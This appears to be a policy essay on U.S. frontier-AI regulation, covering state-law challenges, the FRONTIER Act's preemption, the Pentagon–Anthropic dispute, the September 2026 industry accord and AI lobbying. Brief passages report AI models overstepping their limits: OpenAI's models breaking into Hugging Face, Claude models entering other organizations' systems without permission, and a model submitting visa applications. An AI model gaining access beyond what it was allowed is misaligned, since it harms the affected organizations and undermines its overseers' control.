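Companies have done better in other speech challenges. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law on election deepfakes. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they handle hate speech and disinformation. A frontier developer could cite that decision against SB 53, which also makes companies publish their policies. California would answer that a description of safety tests is factual and doesn't require the company to take a position on a political controversy.

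The administration can't rely on this argument as freely as a company can, because the First Amendment binds the federal government too. If a court held that California may not require safety reports, Congress probably couldn't require them either. The FTC's proposal has a similar problem. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) raises First Amendment objections to federal officials policing the accuracy of a model's answers.

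### Laws that affect other states

Trump complained in the order that some state AI laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". Pork producers made much the same complaint about California's rules on pig confinement in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). All nine justices rejected the idea that large effects in other states automatically make a state law invalid. An AI company therefore can't win just by showing that a California rule changed a model that people use in Ohio.

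A company can still try the balancing test from *Pike*. Six justices kept that test available in *Ross*, and four of them would have let the pork producers' case continue. A challenger with strong evidence of costs might do better than the producers did. A frontier developer would struggle to find such evidence against SB 53, since publishing a safety framework costs a tiny fraction of what training a model does.

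States are more likely to lose in court when they regulate transactions that take place outside their borders. In June 2025 the Eighth Circuit ruled that a Minnesota law against large price increases on generic drugs probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause, because it could affect sales between companies outside the state. The court declined to rehear the case two months later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025).

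Suppose Illinois demanded an audit of a model that a company trained in Texas and never offered in Illinois. A court might well compare that demand to the drug-price law. If people in Illinois used the model every day, the state could compare its audit to California's pork rule, which applied to meat that Californians bought. Most frontier models are available in every state, so their developers usually have the weaker argument.

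### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that federal preemption will take a bipartisan compromise in Congress. The leading attempt is the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its preemption would last three years.

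People on both sides objected to the draft. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the draft was the best federal framework so far but that its preemption clause would make it harmful overall. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

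The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers in three tiers. Larger developers must also do everything required of smaller ones.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal requirements; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
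| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a federally licensed organization to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

These duties are stricter than California's. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets each company set its own. The licensed organizations would judge whether a developer has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the expected benefits outweigh it. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a developer that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

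The bill would also close the gap that California discovered after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours. The commerce secretary could also temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

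### What states would lose

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the sponsors aimed this clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers. Section 9 doesn't define "new", so California could argue that its law, SB 53, survives because it is older than the bill, but the sponsors' summary would make that argument hard to win.

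A savings clause preserves laws that apply generally and don't target AI developers. It also preserves rules for people and businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and rules for state governments' own purchases. States could therefore continue suing OpenAI over ChatGPT under their older consumer-protection laws.

States would lose much of their power to write the rules for frontier developers, but their attorneys general could help enforce the federal law. They could sign up to receive companies' reports, and they could sue for the federal fines unless the US attorney general was already suing over the same violation.

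Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for federal assessments would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support his criticism. Existing large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and very large developers would not need a licensed assessor until a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients. During that time, California could not enforce the duties in SB 53 that the bill displaced. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but the preemption in the July version has no end date.

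Carson also worries that courts could apply the preemption clause to ordinary safety problems. The clause on incident reporting covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", whatever its size. Suppose a state required makers of diagnostic software to report errors that injured patients. A company could argue that Section 9 blocks the requirement, even if its model is far too small for the federal reporting duty to apply. If that argument succeeded, patients would lose the state rule without gaining a federal one.

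The clause also covers only state laws on disclosure, audits or incident reports, not laws that simply forbid companies to train or release certain models. California's proposed power to order an emergency shutdown might therefore survive, although its proposal for mandatory outside testing would not. A developer could still argue for implied preemption, as Honda successfully did in *Geier*, by saying that a state shutdown order might interfere with the federal system for suspending models.

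### Trahan's proposal for a floor

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated bill that would change the preemption clause to set a federal minimum, leaving more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet available.

A floor would make some comparisons simple. The bill's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is stricter than California's 15 days, so it would override California's. But if a state required an audit every two years and made companies publish the whole report, it is unclear whether that would protect people better than an annual audit with parts of the report redacted. Unless Congress let an agency decide, developers and states would fight over such questions in court.

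A floor would also give the industry much less of what it wants from preemption, because companies would have to follow the federal law and still check every state for stricter rules. Trump might not accept it either, since he asked for a minimally burdensome standard. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the July bill as still in committee, with six sponsors, three from each party. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Trahan will then have more Democratic votes, but she would still need Republicans in the Senate.

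### One national rule or many state rules?

Opponents of state AI laws often call them a patchwork. A company that operates nationally has to find out what each state requires and may have to run several compliance programs. Trump's order argues that this is especially hard for startups, which have fewer lawyers.

The CCIA, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

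The CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. This count doesn't measure the burden on companies. A law on election deepfakes and a law on medical chatbots may apply to different companies, and complying with two nearly identical laws costs little more than complying with one. The laws on frontier developers are similar because New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53.

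Differing state and city rules are a bigger problem for businesses that use AI than for frontier developers. A national retailer that screens job applicants with software may need an audit in New York City, have to give notices in Colorado and face different requirements in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would leave those rules in place. It would mainly standardize rules for frontier developers, whose obligations are already similar from state to state and who can most easily afford lawyers.

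A better argument for a national rule is that one state's decisions affect people who can't vote there. Californians elect the legislators who wrote SB 53, but a rule on training would change models that people in all 50 states use. If California delayed a useful medical model by six months, patients in Ohio would wait too. The same reasoning supports strict national rules, because a cyberattack or an epidemic that began with a badly tested model would cross state lines. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state office lacks.

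The traditional case for state laws is that states can try different policies and learn from the results. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory without putting the rest of the country at risk. Something like this has happened with frontier AI. California's SB 53 came first, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar definition of catastrophic risk and similar safety frameworks. Congress can now draft a law with some knowledge of how SB 53 has worked.

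The comparison with a laboratory has limits. Two states can compare how well their audits or incident reports work, but not how many catastrophes their laws prevented, because catastrophes are rare and the same models are available in both states. A mistake in one state's rules for frontier models could also harm people elsewhere, a risk Brandeis thought state experiments avoided.

A more practical advantage of state laws is that they already exist. The 2025 moratorium would have removed them without replacing them, so it was hard to defend as a way to get one good national rule. The FRONTIER Act would impose federal duties in exchange, and those duties are stronger than California's. But a federal ceiling would make the whole country depend on the Commerce Department to write strict requirements and license competent assessors. If a future administration neglected those jobs, states could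 sue over violations of the federal rules but could not write better ones. A federal floor would let states add stricter rules as a backup, but businesses would get less of the uniformity they want.

### Would city laws fall too?

The main preemption proposals in Congress would have covered cities. The 2025 moratorium applied to local as well as state regulation, and the FRONTIER Act would bind any "political subdivision of a State". Judges would therefore not have to decide whether "State" includes cities, a question they faced in the pesticide case.

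The effect on New York City's AI bills would depend on whether they apply to developers or users. The council could not require a developer to hire a validator to check how it manages catastrophic risk. It could probably still require landlords or hospitals to test the AI systems they use, because the savings clause preserves local rules for users. The city's hiring law would survive for the same reason. Bloomington's ban on superintelligence, if its council ever put it into force, might fall outside Section 9, since a ban on deployment is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reports.

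Whether the savings clause protects city purchasing is less certain, because it mentions only purchases by "State governments". A company might argue that a city can't demand incident reports in a contract. The city would have a good answer, because a buyer that states its terms is not adopting a regulation. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding local governments to the clause.

The executive order puts less pressure on cities than on states, because it mentions only state laws and the broadband money goes to states. The Justice Department could still sue a city without relying on the order, and agencies could try to attach AI conditions to grants that cities receive directly.

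If Congress set only a minimum standard for AI regulation, states could still stop their cities from going further. California's SB 53, for example, would stop San Francisco from adopting stricter rules on catastrophic risk.

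## What can the federal government make frontier developers do?

No federal law makes a company show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Federal officials could use older powers on frontier developers, but President Trump's administration has mostly asked for safety measures instead of ordering them. When the administration announced an agreement with six AI companies in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance praised its preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

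### Powers the government already has

| Lever | Legal basis | What officials can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Federal procurement law | Set contract terms, or buy from a competitor |
| Supply-chain designation | Two procurement statutes, one for the military and one for all agencies | Exclude a company's products from certain contracts |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Require a license to send chips or other technology abroad |
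| Defense production | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Put government orders ahead of other customers' orders and demand information |
| Classified access | The president's authority over national-security secrets | Grant or withdraw clearances and access to secret networks |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission Act | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices |
| A new statute | Congress's power over trade between states | Require tests, audits or licenses for models |

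Whether the government uses the Defense Production Act to get information from AI developers depends largely on who is president. In October 2023 President Biden used it to order companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The act didn't change, so a future president could order the same reports without a new law, provided Congress keeps renewing the act. Companies might argue in court that Congress meant the act for steel and ammunition rather than safety reports, and no judge has settled that question.

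In August 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. This is good evidence that export controls give the government leverage over chipmakers, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models rather than chips. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have required licenses to export the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025. Even that rule would not have made a company test a model it offered only to Americans.

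The Federal Trade Commission can sue a developer that lies about safety, but it generally can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it usually obtains an order against the company and can then fine the company for breaking it. The administration has been loosening this control. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary of the White House's plan, lists a review of the commission's earlier actions. In December 2025, the commission cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

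### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government used its power as a buyer most aggressively against Anthropic, in a dispute about what the military could do with the company's models. In 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026, it told its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

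In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits, or to designate the company a supply-chain risk and exclude it from military work. These threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that Claude is essential to national defense and the second that it is a danger.

Hegseth never carried out the first threat, and it might have failed. Under the act's regulations, a supplier can refuse a government order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and weapons were such terms.

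On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The administration allowed up to six months to phase Claude out, which suggests that the military could not easily replace it.

The department relied on both procurement statutes in the table. Companies have to challenge designations under the two statutes in different courts, so Anthropic sued twice. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

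The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand. In practice that favors the government, because one valid designation is enough to keep Anthropic out of the contracts it covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Appeals courts rarely grant such requests, and this one had apparently not answered by early December.

The government could also use the majority's reasoning against Anthropic's competitors, since nearly all of them can update or restrict a model after selling access to it. A company that depends on military contracts now has a reason not to ask for limits like Anthropic's.

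Still, the government didn't get what it originally wanted, which was Claude without the limits. Anthropic could afford to refuse. The contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1.4% of the company's annualized revenue of roughly $14 billion in February. In September, while one designation was still in force, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A startup that earned most of its revenue from the military would probably have had to give in.

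The government could also do without Anthropic, because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's decision. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them or use weaker models. A buyer's power over one AI company therefore depends heavily on what the others will agree to.

The dispute is a poor model for safety regulation, since the government was trying to remove a developer's restrictions. But a different administration could use purchasing to require safety measures, for example by buying only models that an independent auditor had tested. That condition would be easier to defend in court than punishing a company for what it had said.

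### Tests that companies may decline

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and signed its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. According to the consulting firm EY, the administration announced voluntary agreements on 5 May 2026 with several leading developers for access to their models before release.

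Companies can refuse to let CAISI test a model, and those that agree can release it whatever the testers find. If testers discovered that a new model could break into the software that controls a power grid, they could warn the company and suggest safeguards, and officials elsewhere could prepare for attacks. The company could still release the model without breaking any federal testing rule.

Trump extended this voluntary approach in an executive order on 2 June. Under it, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for cyber operations 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

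An earlier draft of the order proposed a 90-day review. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Newsday. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* quotes a consultant who attributes the delay to industry pushback, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides then persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, and the final text changed little except for the shorter review. The industry therefore seems to have had some leverage over the length of the review, which companies were already free to refuse.

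Companies have reasons to take part in voluntary government testing. Government testers may know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company doesn't, and cooperating makes mandatory testing look less necessary. A developer may also worry about offending an administration that has already punished Anthropic for refusing something else. The California ruling should make open retaliation riskier for officials, but a company would struggle to prove that it lost a contract because it declined a test.

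The administration has kept the framework for the reviews confidential, so the public doesn't know what the testers look for or what they do when they find a problem, and can't judge how well the reviews work. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of six companies signed an agreement titled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Amodei signed four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic.

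Each company promised to take four steps:

1. Run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces.
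2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
4. Assign an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive reports from the teams and auditors.

The clause about hacking reflects recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents during testing (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

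The four steps resemble the way public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee, but financial audits have legal backing that the accord lacks. Executives must personally certify their company's accounts and can go to prison for lying, and a federal oversight board inspects the auditors. Congress added much of this in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and it emerged that its auditor had missed or tolerated large frauds. Under the accord, each AI company picks and pays its own auditor, and nobody checks whether the auditor is competent.

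The accord sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies acknowledged, however, that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu, while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

The Federal Trade Commission could still sue a company that broke its promise. The commission has often sued companies for violating their own published privacy policies, on the theory that a broken public promise deceives customers. It could bring a similar case against a developer that advertised an independent audit of its safety controls but had never hired an auditor. A vague promise would be harder to enforce. If the developer hired an auditor but let it see almost nothing, the commission would have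 to show that customers reasonably expected more.

### What became of the promises of 2023

The Biden administration obtained similar promises in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies, including Nvidia and Apple, joined later. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the 2026 accord.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 in the end | 6 |
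| Outside checks | Outside experts test models before release | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Board oversight | None | An independent committee |
| Public information | Reports on each major model's abilities and limits | None specified |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies using only what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on the promise to protect models from theft. Some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, so the scores measure disclosure better than safety. A promise that outsiders can't verify still gives the government little leverage, whether or not the company keeps it.

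The companies had agreed to follow the 2023 commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and Congress never passed any. In October 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act to make some of the information-sharing compulsory, but Trump ended that requirement 15 months later.

The accord improves on the earlier promises by making particular people inside each company responsible for safety. It is weaker on disclosure, because the 2023 signers promised to publish information about their models, which the public could at least read and criticize.

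### Deadlines and overseers

On 4 October, shortly after telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", Trump announced a task force named the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic before its designation, is one of the vice chairs.

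The task force took its first "action" after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It formally adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

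That warning is more than a moral appeal, because the task force's members run agencies with real powers. Ferguson's commission can sue companies, and the Pentagon can stop buying from them. But the accord does not supply a law that a company could be accused of breaking.

The signers had set no dates for their promises in September. On 3 December they met the task force and agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

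| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make it much easier to catch a company that does nothing. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the audit is any good, since the companies set no date for finishing it and write the minimum standards themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement in which the companies promise only to "aim" to hold the board meeting. Apparently no company had named its auditor by early December.

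It is hard to say how much the accord has changed. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using outside evaluators, and companies covered by the Illinois audit law would have needed an auditor even if Trump had not asked for one. The best evidence of federal leverage would be a change at a company that had resisted outside scrutiny, and it is too early to look for that. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is sticking with self-regulation.

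### A request about cryptography

In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and intercepts foreign ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. According to Digg's summary of that report, the NSA also wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography, and the companies had told the government.

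The companies answered on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause. Two days earlier, the task force and the accord's signers had repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post.

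The NSA probably had to ask, because it has no clear power to order a pause. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or paid for. Nuclear weapon designs are an exception, because a 1946 law and its successor make them secret no matter who works them out. Congress has never passed a similar law for cryptography. Another statute lets officials keep a patent application secret, but a company can avoid this by not applying.

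This kind of request has a precedent from the late 1970s, when the NSA worried about academic research on codes and some researchers agreed to send it their papers before publication. The arrangement was voluntary, and academics still published most of their work. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that export rules restricting a mathematician's encryption software violated the First Amendment, but it later withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case.

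The companies did some of what the NSA wanted by restricting access, but this shows little about the agency's leverage. They had their own reasons to keep a code-breaking method from criminals, and may have restricted access before the NSA asked. Their refusal to announce a pause is more informative, because it suggests that a security agency could not get one just by asking.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, gives a reason to resist a pause. Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries of weaknesses in codes will stay inside one country or a few companies. If researchers in China found the same weaknesses during an American pause, American banks would have lost time they could have used to replace their codes. The NSA could reply that each new attack is also something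 criminals could steal. Whether a pause is wise depends on how quickly others could find the same flaws and how long the repairs would take, and outsiders don't know either of these things.

### What Congress could require

Congress could turn any of these requests into orders. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of the most advanced models take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. A company that sold a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day, whereas one that declines CAISI's tests owes nothing. The bill would not require any particular test result, so it would still leave most decisions about release to the companies.

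By early December 2026, the Senate had apparently not passed this bill or any other broad safety bill for frontier models. Pending bills expire when the session ends in January, and the FRONTIER Act faces the same deadline in the House. Either bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The new Democratic majorities can investigate companies without the president's approval. Committees can subpoena companies as well as officials, and lying to Congress is a crime. In 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies testified under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Internal documents soon contradicted them, and the Justice Department opened an investigation. The hearing made the companies' position much harder to defend in later lawsuits, though it didn't regulate cigarettes.

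If an AI company ignored a subpoena, the House or Senate could vote to hold it in contempt. Justice Department prosecutors, who work for the president, decide whether to bring charges, so a company with allies in the White House might risk ignoring the subpoena. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce its subpoena against a private company, which is slower but doesn't depend on the Justice Department.

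The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees, including a new commerce secretary or trade commissioner, unless they promise to act on AI. Congress has to pass spending bills every year, and Democrats could insist on funding for CAISI or try to bar agencies from spending money on lawsuits against state AI laws. Trump could veto the bill, but that would risk a government shutdown, so he might accept an AI provision that he would not sign on its own.

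A committee could also use its subpoenas to strengthen the accord. The companies have promised to hire auditors but apparently not to publish what the auditors find. A committee could demand the reports, question the auditors under oath and publish what it learned, though it could not order a company to fix a problem.

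## How do AI companies influence the rules that apply to them?

AI companies lobby officials, help draft bills, hire former government staff and pay for academic research, and their executives and investors fund election campaigns. They sometimes sue, or warn that they might leave a jurisdiction. Most of these activities are legal and some improve the rules, though critics often call the result regulatory capture.

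### What counts as regulatory capture

In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry often seeks out regulation, which is then usually "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the federal board that licensed American airlines. It had not let any new major carrier start since 1938, so the existing airlines faced less competition and could charge more.

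Later scholars pointed out that an industry can also gain from weak rules, or from strict ones that nobody enforces. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in which capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition is too broad to be useful here, because it would count a nurses' union that won a rule on hospital chatbots as having captured the government.

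*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition of capture. The policy must go against the public interest, and it must result from the industry's influence on policymakers. If a company shows a legislator that a badly worded bill would ban spam filters, and the legislator fixes the wording, the company has influenced the law, but this isn't capture because the public is better off. A bad law that legislators write without the industry's influence isn't capture either.

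Ordinary lobbying is an attempt to persuade, and it becomes regulatory capture only if it succeeds and the public loses. The same is true when companies give legislators expert advice. A legislator who wants to know how long a safety test takes may have to ask a company that runs such tests, and may not be able to tell whether the company is answering honestly or exaggerating the delay to get the test removed from the bill.

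In 2013 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed a demanding test for claims of capture. Anyone who makes such a claim should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted to cause that shift. Successive drafts of a bill are good evidence for the second step, and letters from companies are good evidence for the third. The first step is the hardest for AI because people disagree about what the rules are for. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals, including innovation, privacy and preventing harm.

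In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules with the changes agencies then made. Agencies tended to move the rules toward what businesses had asked for, but did not do the same for other groups. That shows influence, though it may be partly because businesses sent better-informed comments.

### How much the companies spend on lobbying

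Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Meta spent the most of any large technology company that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, an article on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, reports the Financial Times's figures for the first half of the year.

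| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July–September | About $7.5 million |
| Google | January–June | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January–June | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million |

These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, so they overstate its spending on AI rules. In the first quarter Microsoft also lobbied on taxes and software patents, and Meta on privacy and children's safety online, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The totals also leave out lobbying in the states, which have passed most of the AI laws.

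Lobbying is cheap for these companies. The $3.53 million Anthropic spent on lobbying was about 0.05% of what it would have earned in six months at February's rate. The money buys access to officials more than it buys votes. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six AI companies early in the year, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers from both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A parents' group that wants stricter rules for chatbots would struggle to get all those meetings.

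Companies also lobby through trade associations, which lets a company appear more supportive of regulation than the association it funds. One congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations tend to oppose any rules for general-purpose AI.

### Advice, jobs and research money

Companies know far more than officials about how their models work, and they choose what to share. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight over technical details, because they have the data and legislators don't. The staffer compared debating companies on these details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A debate about which safety test is most accurate can also exclude people who have a stake in the answer but no technical training, such as patients or teachers.

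Governments could reduce this dependence by hiring their own experts, but companies often hire those experts away. Wei and colleagues give the example of a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Federal law makes senior Senate staff wait a year before lobbying the Senate, though they may advise a company's lobbyists in the meantime. A staffer who hopes for such a job might also go easier on the industry while still in government, though that would be very hard to prove.

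Companies fund many of the academics whom officials might consult instead of the companies themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites research finding that a large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. This is weak evidence of bias, because the figure counts a small award from years ago the same as a current salary. Companies also don't need to change anyone's mind, because they can fund researchers who already agree with them, whose views then reach officials more often.

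*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also warns about calls to wait for more evidence, which tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used for years to delay regulation. It notes that some people who make this argument about AI don't prominently disclose their industry ties. But the argument can be right, because a legislature that requires a safety test before anyone knows whether the test works may waste money and give people false confidence. A fairer way to judge such a call is to ask what evidence would be enough and whether the company is letting outsiders collect it.

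A lawsuit can put pressure on legislators even if no judge rules on it, as xAI's suit against Colorado may have done. A warning that companies or workers will leave can also put pressure on them. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener that his bill on frontier models could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill would still have applied to a company that left but kept offering its models in California, but the state would have lost the income tax paid by the company's employees. When Attorney General Rob Bonta allowed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he listed the company's promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won.

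### What studies of capture have found

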